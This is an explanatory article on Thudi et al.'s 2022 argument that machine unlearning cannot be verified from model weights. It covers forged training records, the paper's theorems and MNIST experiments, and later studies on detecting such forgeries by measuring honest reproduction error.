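# Thudi et al. (2022) on why machine unlearning cannot be verified from model weights

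## What machine unlearning claims, and why the final weights cannot prove it

Machine unlearning means changing or replacing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training data no longer influence it. Model owners usually do this when someone asks for their data to be removed. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Anvith Thudi, Hengrui Jia, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot, of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, argued that nobody can confirm such a removal by examining the finished model, because training with the data and training without them can produce the same model. They concluded that an outsider can audit only the claim that the owner ran a particular procedure designed for outside inspection. The first version of the paper is dated 22 October 2021, and a revision followed in February 2022. The paper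 appeared at the 31st USENIX Security Symposium, a computer-security conference, in August 2022.

### Why deleting a record leaves the model as it was

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*. On certain grounds, the organisation that controls their personal data must erase it without undue delay. Withdrawn consent is one such ground if the organisation has no other lawful basis for the processing, according to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. If the data is a row in a database, the organisation can erase it by deleting the row.

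A neural network has no such row. It consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the standard way of adjusting them is minibatch gradient descent. The training program starts from some initial weights and draws a minibatch, a small group of training examples. A loss function measures how wrong the model's predictions on those examples are, and the program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss:

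wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/b) · Σᵢ ∇L(wₜ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here wₜ stands for the weights before the step, b for the number of examples in the minibatch, (xᵢ, yᵢ) for an example and its correct answer, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, and η for the step size. The program repeats this step many times.

Erasing an example from the disk after training does not change the weights. The example has already altered them, and every later training step built on that alteration. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave this as one reason why removal is hard. They added that training draws its minibatches at random, and that no efficient method measures how a single example affected the weights of a complex model. The European Data Protection Board has warned that personal data "may still remain 'absorbed' in the parameters" (quoted in Graßhoff, Hansen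 and colleagues, 2026, *Models in the dark*). Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report that the Board published without endorsing its views, concluded that erasure requires deleting both the stored data and their influence on the model.

Exact unlearning achieves the second deletion by retraining from scratch, wholly or in part, without the data. Bourtoule and colleagues made this faster by splitting the training set into shards, training one model on each and combining their predictions by vote. A removal request then requires retraining only part of one model. This was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, with a loss of less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, it was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy (counting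 a prediction as right if the true label was among the top five) fell by 19.45 points, though starting from a pretrained model could reduce this loss considerably.

Approximate unlearning is appealing because it avoids full retraining. It edits the existing weights to resemble those that retraining would have produced. One such method, Amnesiac Machine Learning, records the updates that involved each example and later subtracts them from the final weights. The subtraction doesn't remove the example's indirect effect on later training steps. Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proof that its outputs follow almost the same distribution as retraining's. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives such a proof for linear classifiers. Its method applies one corrective step to the weights and uses random noise in the training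 loss to hide the small remaining error.

The law has not settled which of these is sufficient. Graßhoff and colleagues report that some scholars read Article 17 as entitling a person to demand full retraining, while the French regulator, the CNIL, accepts very high cost as a ground for refusal. They also note that controllers who use approximate methods must verify the result, though no standard mechanism exists for doing so.

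### Three meanings of "unlearned"

Retraining without the data is the standard for all these methods. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) proposes judging a model by its outputs instead, though it still calls the retrained model the de facto gold standard. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that a method should be called unlearning only if it aims to match retraining. But "as if retrained" can mean at least three things.

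- (a) The weights could have come from training without the point.
- (b) The weights are close to those of a model retrained without the point.
- (c) The removal procedure produces each possible model about as often as retraining without the point would.

Meanings (a) and (b) are properties of one set of weights. A month before the paper on auditable definitions, Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) recommended a measure of type (b) in *Unrolling SGD*, the straight-line distance between the edited weights and the retrained ones. They argued that a small distance implies good scores on many other measures.

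Meaning (c) is a property of a procedure. It refers to a distribution of models because retraining does not always produce the same one. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that different random seeds change the initial weights and the order of the minibatches, which leads to slightly different models. The certified version of (c) requires that, for any set of possible models, the probability that the removal procedure produces a model in that set matches the probability that retraining does, up to a fixed factor controlled by a privacy parameter. A looser form also allows a small extra difference, δ.

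### The argument about weights

Against definitions by weights, the reasoning of Thudi and colleagues runs as follows.

1. A model counts as unlearned if training without the point could have produced its weights, or weights close to them.
2. Some weights can result both from training with the point and from training without it.
3. Therefore a model that trained on the point, and that nobody has altered since, can count as unlearned.

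The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which the paper first illustrates with a deliberately simple case. Suppose a model's owner has identical data points from two people but trained on only one of them, and the person whose point was used now asks for its removal. Had the owner used the other person's copy at the same steps, every update would have been the same, and so would the final weights. The question is whether the owner may therefore leave the model unchanged. Thudi and colleagues compare the situation to a Lego castle built from borrowed blocks. A friend wants a block back, and the builder hands over an identical one from another friend without touching the castle. A reader who finds that acceptable then has to consider a builder who paints other blocks to look like the missing one. The painting stands for what the researchers call forging, the search for different examples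 that give nearly the same update.

Thudi et al. describe the result as a self-contradiction, since the same weights are both unlearned and not unlearned. A defender of (a) can avoid the contradiction by accepting that the model counts as unlearned. On this view, if the model could just as well have arisen without my data, it reveals nothing about me, and I have no complaint. Thudi et al. grant that this ambiguity looks like a form of privacy. But the defender can no longer claim that passing the test shows that anyone did anything, because the owner of the ambiguous model passes without having removed any data.

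Parts of this were already known. Bourtoule and colleagues had noted that models trained on different datasets can have the same weights, so identical weights can conceal a point that nobody removed. They therefore treated the training algorithm itself as the evidence of removal. Guo and colleagues had rejected meaning (b) because weights close to the retrained model's can still reveal a removed point. In their example, a regression model gives a certain weight a non-zero value only if a particular point was in the training set. An edit that shrinks this weight almost to zero brings the model very close to the retrained one but still reveals that the point was there. A survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), pairs the paper with the further problem for (b) that weights far from the retrained ones do not show that unlearning failed, since many different weights may work equally well.

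Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) make a similar point with a different argument in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*. Large models can fit their training data perfectly, and a model that does so also fits the data that remains after a deletion. If any best fit to the remaining data counts as unlearned, the original model qualifies without any change, although it may still carry information about the deleted data. Block et al. therefore accept only the simplest of the models that fit the remaining data.

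Thudi and colleagues treat the model's owner as an adversary, whereas Bourtoule and colleagues had written of an honest service provider. The adversarial owner holds every intermediate version of the model and wants to keep the model exactly as it is while persuading a verifier (an outside party such as a regulator) that unlearning took place. Shrishak's report presented the argument to data-protection authorities as a basic concern that the usual tests of approximate unlearning do not address.

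### A worked example

A model with a single weight w illustrates the scope of the argument. The model predicts y as wx, and its loss on an example (x, y) is ½(wx − y)². Training takes one gradient step from w = 0, with step size 0.1, on a random pair drawn from the four examples (1,2), (1,4), (2,1) and (2,2). The slope of the loss is (wx − y)x, which equals −xy at w = 0, so the step sets w to 0.1 times the average of xy over the pair.

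| Pair drawn | Average of xy | w after the step | Possible without (1,2)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2), (2,1) | 2 | 0.2 | no |
| (1,2), (1,4) | 3 | 0.3 | no |
| (1,2), (2,2) | 3 | 0.3 | no |
| (1,4), (2,1) | 3 | 0.3 | yes |
| (2,1), (2,2) | 3 | 0.3 | yes |
| (1,4), (2,2) | 4 | 0.4 | yes |

Suppose the person whose data is (1,2) asks for its removal, and the owner presents a model with w = 0.3. The pair (1,2), (1,4) gives that weight, but so does the pair (2,1), (2,2), which has no examples in common with the first. Half of the six possible pairs contain (1,2), and so do half of the four pairs that give 0.3, so a verifier who learns the weight knows no more than before about whether (1,2) was used. Under meaning (a), the model is already unlearned.

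The final weights cannot prove unlearning under meaning (b) either. Two times in three, retraining on the other three examples gives 0.3, exactly matching the untouched model. The other third of the time, retraining gives 0.4, which differs from the untouched model by 0.1, but two retraining runs can also differ from each other by 0.1.

Some weights are unambiguous. A verifier who knows the four examples, the starting point and the step size can infer from 0.2 that the step used (1,2), and from 0.4 that it did not. The argument still holds because it needs only some ambiguous weights, but "the weights cannot show it" is therefore a claim about what weights guarantee in general. The match between the two pairs is also fragile. The examples (1,2) and (2,1) have equal slopes at w = 0, but at w = 0.3 their slopes are −1.7 and −0.8, so a second step would need a different substitute. None of the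 other three examples matches (1,2) at every value of w, as an identical copy would.

### The objection from distributions

With all four examples in the set, w is 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Without (1,2), it is 0.3 or 0.4 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Because these distributions differ, an owner's policy of doing nothing does not count as unlearning under meaning (c), which is the result one would want. That policy gives 0.2 with probability 1/6 and retraining never does, so the policy could meet a certified guarantee only if δ were at least 1/6.

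Meaning (c) also rules out a subtler policy, in which the owner keeps the model whenever its weights could have arisen without (1,2) and retrains only when w is 0.2. Every model released under this policy satisfies (a). But the policy produces 0.3 with probability 7/9, while retraining would produce it with probability 6/9, so the policy is not exact unlearning in the sense of (c). It would still satisfy a certified guarantee loose enough to allow a factor of 1.5.

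This is the main objection to the paper. Meaning (c) applies to procedures, not single models, so one ambiguous model cannot refute it. It was also in use before the paper. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) defined deletion by equality of distributions, Bourtoule and colleagues and Guo and colleagues used related definitions, and Triantafillou and colleagues present (c) as the established definition today. In their introduction, Thudi and colleagues nonetheless list Guo and colleagues among those who define unlearning by closeness of weights, a definition Guo and colleagues had expressly rejected. Thudi and colleagues later acknowledge that Guo and colleagues, among others, also require matching distributions. Their claim to have invalidated "all existing approximate approaches" is too broad if it refers to the definitions those approaches use.

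It is fairer as a description of practice. *Unrolling SGD* explains that comparing distributions may require running the training algorithm many times, which approximate methods are meant to avoid, so their designers often used measures based on a single model. The argument does apply to those measures.

Thudi and colleagues have two replies to the objection. The first is that the owner can make the distributions match too. If every minibatch containing the removed point has a substitute, the owner can draw each substitute with the combined probability of all the minibatches it stands in for. This works in the example above if we add a second copy of (1,2). Training on the five points then gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If the owner removes one copy and draws the remaining pairs with suitably unequal probabilities, training can reproduce those figures exactly.

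The reply fails in the original example because no pair of the three remaining points gives 0.2, and no choice of probabilities can make an impossible result happen one time in six. A verifier who accepted an error of 0.1 could accept 0.3 as 0.2, but then could not tell 0.3 from 0.4 either.

A second difficulty arises even where substitutes exist. Guo and colleagues compare the removal procedure with one fixed training algorithm, and an owner who changes the sampling changes that algorithm. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) allows comparison with any "certifying algorithm" that has no access to the removed data, but a single certifying algorithm must work for every dataset and every removal, which rules out the skewed sampler. If the fifth point had been a second copy of (1,4), removing it would leave the same four points, but the owner would now need 0.2 with probability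 0.1 and 0.4 with probability 0.3, the reverse of before. A sampler with access to only the four points cannot meet both requirements. The reply therefore works only against definitions that leave the sampling rule open.

The other reply is stronger. It concedes that certified methods carry rigorous guarantees, but such a guarantee belongs to an algorithm, and the person who asked for removal still needs evidence that the owner ran it. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, make a related complaint that checking guarantees that refer to retraining means comparing the released model with a retrained one that is random and unknown. In the example, an owner who retrained on three points and an owner who did nothing may both hand over 0.3, each with a probability of exactly 2/3. Under meaning (c), only the first owner unlearned anything, which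 is correct. But the verifier would have to know which pair the program drew to tell the two owners apart.

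## Forging a training record: definition, theorems and experiment

A verifier cannot learn from the final weights which minibatches the owner used, but a training record, the saved sequence of weights and minibatches, lists them. An owner who retrained without a person's data could hand over the record of the new run. The verifier would then confirm that the data appear in no minibatch and that the listed minibatches lead to the listed weights. Thudi and colleagues call this scheme "proof of unlearning" and present it as a strawman. They argue that it fails because an owner who never retrained can edit the old record until it passes the same check.

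### A check designed for stolen models

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues devised the check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) for a different dispute, in which two parties both claim to have trained the same model. In a post about the work, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), they point out that training a model such as GPT-3 may cost millions of dollars, which makes theft a serious risk. A thief who copies the finished weights does not get the history of the training run, so the owner can settle the dispute by producing it. This record contains the weights saved at regular intervals, a list of the examples in each minibatch, a cryptographic signature of those examples, and settings such as the step size.

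The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution the owner names. Without this test, a thief could present the stolen weights as the starting point. For each epoch (one pass through the training data), the verifier then picks the intervals over which the weights moved furthest. For each of these intervals, it loads the weights saved at the start, repeats the listed steps on the listed minibatches, and measures the distance from the result to the next saved weights. The record passes if every distance is within a tolerance.

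The verifier must allow some tolerance because rounding and hardware make even an honest repetition slightly inexact. These errors build up, so the verifier repeats short stretches of the run rather than all of it. Jia and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by repeating a run with the same starting weights and minibatches. Their weights differed from the recorded ones by at most about 0.001 of the distance between two independently trained models when they repeated one step at a time, and by 0.955 of that distance when they repeated the whole run in one go.

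Jia and colleagues assume that a thief who steals a model knows its weights, its architecture and even its training data, but not the random choices made during training. The thief must therefore invent a path from random starting weights to the stolen ones. They conclude that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training honestly.

An owner who wants to fake a deletion already has a genuine training record that ends at the right weights, and has to change only the steps that used the deleted example. Each example normally comes up once per epoch, so in the CIFAR-10 runs, which had 390 steps per epoch, an owner faking one deletion could leave 389 steps unchanged in each epoch. Thudi and colleagues extend their Lego comparison to this case. The thief has only the finished castle, while the owner has photographs of it being built and needs to retouch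 a few. They add that this is not an attack on proof-of-learning in its original use.

A tolerance strict enough to catch model thieves may be too loose to verify that data was deleted. Jia and colleagues offer one rule of thumb, which is to set the tolerance at the average size of a few updates. A substitute minibatch could then pass just by moving the weights in roughly the right direction.

### What counts as forging

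Write g(w, B) for the weights that one training step produces from weights w on minibatch B. A training record w₀, B₀, w₁, B₁, … is valid at tolerance ε if

‖wᵢ₊₁ − g(wᵢ, Bᵢ)‖ ≤ ε for every step i,

where the bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. A record can therefore be valid even though nobody ever carried out the steps it lists. Thudi and colleagues build on exactly this. In their framework, a model could have come from a dataset if and only if some valid record on that dataset leads to it.

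A training record is exact if it has no error at any step. A forging map takes every exact record on a dataset D to a record on another dataset D′ that keeps all the weights, draws its minibatches from D′, and is valid at tolerance ε. If such a map exists, D′ forges D. For a deletion request, D′ is D without the point x\* to be deleted. The owner applies the map, leaves the model unchanged, and submits a record in which x\* never appears.

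In the one-weight model from the previous section, replacing the pair (1,2), (1,4) with (2,1), (2,2) forges, with zero error, a record that ends at 0.3. But a forging map has to handle every record on D, including the one that ends at 0.2, so the smaller dataset forges the larger one only if the verifier tolerates an error of 0.1. The larger dataset trivially forges the smaller one, since it contains every pair in the smaller one.

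By Theorem 1, two datasets forge each other with zero error exactly when they can produce the same sequences of weights. If they forge each other, any sequence that one can produce, the other can produce too, because a forging map by definition never changes the weights. Conversely, if they can produce the same sequences, one can build the map by choosing, for each sequence, a series of minibatches from the other dataset that yields it.

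Theorem 1 covers which weights are possible but not how often they occur. The four examples and the five-point set with a second copy of (1,2) therefore forge each other exactly, even though the probabilities differ. So the theorem does not help answer the objection from distributions, and Thudi and colleagues write that it adds little to their argument about unlearning.

Exact matches need coincidences of this kind. For a tolerance ε above zero, Thudi and colleagues give two conditions under which forging is possible. If moving an example by a distance s changes the resulting weights by at most L·s, any substitute within ε/L of the original will pass. Alternatively, a dataset may be varied enough to reproduce the update from any possible example to within ε, at all the weights a run might pass through. Such a dataset would be a "universal" forger, though they concede that it could be difficult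 to build.

### Why large minibatches resemble one another

Both conditions require the owner to have particular examples, whereas Theorem 2 relies only on averaging. Suppose that every minibatch in D and D′ consists of b examples drawn independently from one distribution. Starting from fixed weights w, a training step on a single random example produces new weights with mean μ and total variance σ², which is the sum of the variances of the individual weights.

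1. Averaging over b independent examples leaves the mean at μ and divides the variance by b. After a minibatch step, the squared distance from μ is therefore σ²/b on average.
2. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages A reaches a value c with probability at most A/c. Taking the squared distance as the quantity and ε² as c, a minibatch update misses μ by more than ε with probability at most r = σ²/(bε²).
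3. Two updates that both lie within ε of μ lie within 2ε of each other, so the verifier's tolerance in this theorem is 2ε.
4. The original minibatch lands near μ with probability at least 1 − r, and at least one of n candidate substitutes does so with probability at least 1 − rⁿ. The owner can therefore forge one step with probability at least (1 − r)(1 − rⁿ).
5. Thudi and colleagues multiply this figure over the m steps of a record and over all α records that D allows.

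The result, with σ² set to its largest value at any weights in those records, is

P(D′ forges D at tolerance 2ε) ≥ [(1 − r)(1 − rⁿ)]^(mα).

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, but they all use the same candidates. Adding the probabilities of failure avoids that assumption and gives a bound of 1 − mα(r + rⁿ), which supports the same conclusion when r is small enough.

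The bound is weak at ordinary scales. For example, it is weak for a single record of 1,000 steps, even with enough candidates to make rⁿ negligible (four are plenty at r = 0.01).

| r | Minibatch size, relative to the first row | Lower bound on the chance of forging all 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.00004 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 0.000001 | 10,000 | 0.999 |

If r were 0.01 for minibatches of 1,000 examples, the last row would require minibatches of ten million. MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset Thudi and colleagues used in their experiment, has only 60,000 training images. Making the tolerance 100 times looser would have the same effect as enlarging the minibatches that much, because r falls with the square of ε. So would making the step size 100 times smaller, since each update is the slope multiplied by the step size. The figures in the table are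 only guarantees, so forging could still succeed where they are low.

The theorem also requires the substitutes to work for every possible record, and the definition does not restrict the order of the minibatches. If the owner divides MNIST into 60 minibatches of 1,000, a record of 1,000 steps can use any of the 60 at each step, so there are about 10¹⁷⁷⁸ possible records. This makes the bound practically zero for any realistic r. The requirement is far stronger than a cheating owner needs, because the owner has to forge only one record. The theorem is useful mainly because the bound approaches 1 for every tolerance above zero as b grows while n, m and α stay fixed.

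### From the limit to an existence theorem

Theorem 3 applies this limit to an owner who can choose any minibatch size and draw unlimited fresh data from a distribution in which no single point has positive probability. For every tolerance above zero and almost every dataset D, there is then a larger finite dataset that contains D and can be forged using a second finite dataset that shares no points with it.

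By Corollary 2, whatever positive tolerance the verifier sets, there is some dataset whose training records could equally well have come from entirely different data. Thudi and colleagues infer from this that unlearning by minibatch gradient descent "is not well-defined over the logs" (their word for training records).

The theorem disproves the general rule that any valid record without x\* proves training without x\*, since one counterexample is enough. It does not settle whether the record of an ordinary run can be forged. The theorem's dataset is an enlarged one that contains D, whereas the person asking for deletion is concerned with a model that the owner trained on D itself. The theorem also assumes that the verifier fixes the tolerance first, and then shows that a large enough dataset can defeat it. If the dataset is fixed first, the verifier can in principle choose a tolerance below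 the smallest forging error that the dataset permits, unless an exact substitute exists or honest steps produce errors as large. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown what the forgeable examples look like.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, object that a real owner cannot sample indefinitely or draw from the underlying distribution. They add that only finitely many digital images exist, so some of them must have a positive probability. This second point affects the theorem's exact statement more than its practical conclusion, because the number of possible images is enormous and a forger mainly needs to avoid the deleted ones. The shortage of fresh data is a more serious problem, because the proof relies on ever larger minibatches and an owner with a fixed dataset soon runs out of data.

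By contrast, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) conclude in *The Measure of Deception* that a random draw from any reasonably spread-out distribution will almost never produce a forgery at small tolerances. Under mild conditions, they bound the volume of the set of examples whose slope matches a given slope to within ε, and the bound shrinks like ε^((d−k)/2). Here d is the number of features in an example, and k is roughly the number of directions in which one can change the example without much affecting the slope. For linear regression k is 2, so with ten features a tolerance ten times smaller makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. They also extend the result to minibatches.

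This does not contradict Theorem 2, because Dixit and colleagues shrink the tolerance at a fixed minibatch size, while Thudi and colleagues enlarge the minibatch at a fixed tolerance. Which result applies to a real dispute depends on how strict the verifier can be and how closely an owner can match the original updates using data they already have.

### The search for substitutes on MNIST

Thudi and colleagues took their search method from *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. Shumailov and Papernot worked on both papers. The earlier paper showed that an attacker can corrupt a model just by choosing which genuine examples it sees and when. In one attack, the researchers wanted an image classifier to give a chosen label to any picture with a certain visual pattern. They computed the update that pictures with the pattern would cause, drew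 300 random batches of clean pictures, and trained on the batch whose update came closest.

With one pattern and minibatches of 32, the trained classifier gave the chosen label to 91% of marked pictures, compared with 11% after normal training. With another pattern, it gave that label to only 34%. Clean data can therefore imitate an update computed on other data well enough to change what a model does, though not reliably. However, Shumailov and colleagues did not have to satisfy a verifier, and a forger must match the recorded weights much more closely than an attacker who only wants to change a prediction.

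For the forging experiment, Thudi and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on MNIST with a step size of 0.01. They picked a training step that had used some example x\*, drew random minibatches without x\*, computed one step on each, and kept the minibatch whose resulting weights were closest to the recorded ones. With minibatches of 1,000, the forging error was around 10⁻⁶ in 100 trials, each with a randomly chosen example and stage of training. At this step size, that error means the average gradients of the two minibatches differ by about 10⁻⁴.

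Drawing candidates from a larger pool reduced the error only slightly. Swapping individual examples in the best minibatch also helped a little, but the gains levelled off after fewer than ten swaps. When the researchers restricted the search to fixed sets of 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error rose but stayed below 10⁻⁴. An owner could then claim to have deleted the other 59,000 images, if the verifier accepted errors of that size.

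Minibatch size, b, affected the error most. The error dropped steeply as minibatches grew to about 1,000 examples and more slowly after that. In discussing this result, the paper gives an error of about 10⁻⁵ for large minibatches, ten times the figure it reports elsewhere for minibatches of 1,000. Thudi and colleagues describe the decline as roughly proportional to 1/b. Theorem 2 guarantees a slower decline, since the tolerance it needs at a fixed r shrinks only in proportion to 1/√b.

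This search replaces the whole minibatch, but an owner who has to remove one person's example can keep the rest. Suliman and colleagues explain that the substitution then has little effect because it is averaged with the other b − 1 examples. With a minibatch of 1,000 and a step size of 0.01, exchanging one example changes the resulting weights by 10⁻⁵ times the difference between the two examples' slopes. If that difference is 0.1, the forging error is 10⁻⁶ without any search. Faking the deletion of a few scattered examples is therefore easier than faking the deletion of entire minibatches.

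Forging does not necessarily save computation. To remove μ examples from a run of N epochs, the owner must forge about μN steps, and trying M candidates for each takes μNM training steps. With minibatches of 1,000, an epoch of MNIST takes 60 steps. Trying more than 60 candidates per forged step would therefore take more computation than retraining, even for a single deletion, though the owner would still gain the right to keep the old model.

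Thudi and colleagues describe these as initial results. They tested a random sample of steps on one small network, whereas an owner would have to forge every step that used the deleted example, early and late in training. Their figure of 10⁻⁶ also excludes hardware noise, which would add to the error when a verifier repeated the step on another machine. They accept that their attack may not defeat every version of the check, and that a verifier might reasonably accept a version that stops all known attacks. They think this would start an arms race between better forging and better checking. As Suliman and colleagues point out, they also did not compare their forging errors with the errors in an honest owner's record, and without that comparison nobody can tell whether 10⁻⁶ is small enough to deceive a verifier.

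## Whether a forged training record can be detected

Whether a forged record with an error of 10⁻⁶ would deceive a verifier depends on what the verifier compares the error with. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses a lenient comparison. It describes a model owner facing a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in the training set. The owner denies that the example was used by producing a forged training record that omits it.

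Forging a separate record for each of tens of thousands of examples would take too long, so Kong and colleagues let examples share substitutes. At each training step, they split the dataset into a few parts and searched for one substitute minibatch per part that contained none of that part's examples. Every example in the part could then use the same substitute. They also grouped examples ten to a record, and estimated that the whole method was 1,667 times faster than separate searches for 5,000 examples. They counted a record as valid if a membership attack gave the same answers on the original model and on the model produced by the forged minibatches. By this standard, and against five attacks, they could deny having trained on at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10.

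Getting the same answers from an attack on two models is weak evidence of deletion, since an attack that called every example a member would give the same answers on any two models. Against the two attacks designed to rarely mislabel non-members as members, the share of valid records rose to 99.9% and 95.7%, but part of that agreement may arise because these attacks rarely label any example a member. The agreement also doesn't show whether repeating a recorded step gives the recorded weights. Kong and colleagues argue that their owner needs only to raise a reasonable doubt, and that showing that training without the example was feasible is enough, even if the record is fake. But an owner who claims to have deleted someone's data has to show that the deletion happened.

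Some examples are hard to leave out of a forged record, even by the lenient standard. Suppose only one person's data has a non-zero value for some feature, and the model is a logistic regression, which gives each feature its own weight. Only that person's example can change that weight, so no other example can reproduce its update. Kong and colleagues prove a more general version for minibatches of one example, and expect outliers to be hard to forge in neural networks too.

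### Demanding zero error

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, want the verifier to accept no error. A training step is deterministic if the random seeds, software and hardware stay the same, so an honest record should reproduce down to the last bit, and any mismatch points to cheating. A forger would then need substitute data that reproduces the step exactly, and Baluta and colleagues looked for a way to prove that no such data exists for a given step.

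Each example's loss gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight. Two minibatches of the same size cause the same update exactly when their gradients have the same sum. Subtracting one sum from the other cancels the examples the minibatches share, so a forgery requires some of the dataset's gradients, each with a plus or minus sign, to add up to zero for every weight.

There are too many combinations to try, so the check looks only at the last binary digit of each number. Addition carries nothing into that digit, and changing a number's sign doesn't alter it. If a signed combination of lists adds up to zero, the last digits in each position must include an even number of ones. For example, if three lists have the last digits 001, 010 and 100, any selection from them leaves a single one in some position, so no combination can cancel. For a real dataset, a computer can check whether any selection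 passes this test by using elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations. If no selection passes, the step is unforgeable. If one does, the check is inconclusive, because the other digits may not cancel.

Baluta's thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), reports the experiments in detail. The researchers sampled 25 training steps of LeNet5 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they sampled 25 steps of ResNet-mini and 5 of VGG-mini, which are larger image classifiers. The substitutes could come from a pool of 400 minibatches of 64 examples each. All 55 steps were unforgeable. Checking one step took about 23 seconds for LeNet5 and more than two and a half hours for VGG-mini.

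The proof applies only to arithmetic in which the order of addition doesn't affect the total, but it does in the floating-point arithmetic used in ordinary training. When the researchers added up the slopes of one minibatch in 1,000 random orders, they got 1,000 different totals, which differed by between 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻¹². They therefore converted the slopes to numbers with 26 binary places before running the check. On five LeNet5 steps, the check was inconclusive for all five at 13 places or fewer, and ruled out forging for all five at 21 or more. The check therefore doesn't rule out forgeries that match the slopes to within about 10⁻⁴.

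The check also requires more weights than training examples. LeNet5 just meets this condition on MNIST, with 61,706 weights and 60,000 training images. Large language models may not meet it. Baluta mentions one with about 220 million weights and an estimated 365 million training records. The check covers only substitutes from the dataset the owner has released, so it does not rule out synthetic or newly collected ones.

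Baluta and colleagues also argue that small errors grow during training. They trained pairs of models that differed only by rounding errors of a few times 10⁻¹⁴ on the same minibatches for five more epochs. By the end, the largest difference in any single weight was between 0.003 and 0.006. When they put approximately forged weights into a run and continued training on the original data, the result also drifted away from the original model, although for VGG-mini the error took about 8,000 steps to exceed its initial size.

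The growth of small errors during training provides limited evidence against forged records. A forger keeps the original weights in the record, and the verifier restarts each step from those weights, so an error at one step never reaches the next. If the verifier repeated the whole run without restarting, forging errors would grow, but so would honest rounding errors. Error growth is more useful when an owner claims to have retrained a large network but hands over exactly the old weights. A verifier who kept a copy of the old model then has good reason to be suspicious.

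### Measuring the honest error first

Suliman and colleagues accept that zero reproduction error is achievable on the original hardware and software, and perhaps necessary for something like a medical model. But they consider it unrealistic as a general rule, since the verifier often won't have the same machine. They propose measuring the reproduction error of honest records and setting the tolerance no higher than that, so that a forgery succeeds only if its error is of the same order.

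To measure the error in reproducing an honest training record, Thudi et al. trained a fully connected network on tabular data, LeNet on MNIST, a transformer on film reviews and VGGmini on CIFAR-10. The smallest network had 1,601 weights and the largest about 5.7 million. They repeated every recorded step ten times and kept the largest distance from the recorded weights. In float32, the usual 32-bit number format, no error on the original hardware exceeded about 10⁻⁶. The transformer had the largest error, while LeNet with minibatches of 100 stayed around 10⁻⁸. Changing the minibatch size from 50 to 2,000 changed the error by at most a factor of ten.

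Shorter number formats had a larger effect. With float16, the largest errors ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁵ across the four models. With bfloat16, which keeps fewer significant digits, they ranged from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ across the three models reported.

Suliman and colleagues then forged steps from the same records. When they replaced a whole minibatch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest reproduction error in float32 and float16, and about 100 times in bfloat16. A verifier who had measured the reproduction error would have detected every forgery.

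Replacing a single example, which is all that one person's deletion request requires, gave less consistent results. The forging error ranged from about ten times the reproduction error to nearly 100,000 times, but in bfloat16, with minibatches of 100, it was sometimes no larger than the reproduction error. Suliman and colleagues found that the model's loss on the deleted example predicted the forging error, but the deleted image's resemblance to its replacement did not. Once a model fits an example well, the example's gradient is close to zero, and so are the gradients of many others that could replace it.

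With a step size of 0.01 and a minibatch of 100, replacing the deleted example with another keeps the weights within 10⁻⁸ of their recorded values only if the two examples' gradients differ by no more than 0.0001. The model's owner may well find such a match late in training, but finding one is much harder early on, when losses are high. Because the deleted example appears in every epoch, the owner needs a match in the early ones too, and a single failed substitution is enough to expose the record as forged.

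But the verifier has to repeat that particular step. On MNIST, Kong and colleagues trained for 20 epochs with minibatches of 100, or 12,000 steps, only 20 of which use any given example. A verifier who repeated a random 1% of the steps would have an 18% chance of including at least one of those 20. A 95% chance would require repeating about 14% of the steps. Suliman and colleagues say that proving what data a model was trained on requires repeating every step, which may be impossible for large transformers trained on web-scale data.

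### Choosing a tolerance for unfamiliar hardware

Honest errors also depend on which machine repeats the step. Before running an operation, a graphics card normally tests several ways of doing it and picks the fastest, a process called auto-tuning. The choice can change the order in which the card adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. Suliman and colleagues measured the effect for LeNet on two cards, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100.

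| Setting | Repeated on the same card | Repeated on the other card |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-tuning on, minibatches of 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Auto-tuning on, minibatches of 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
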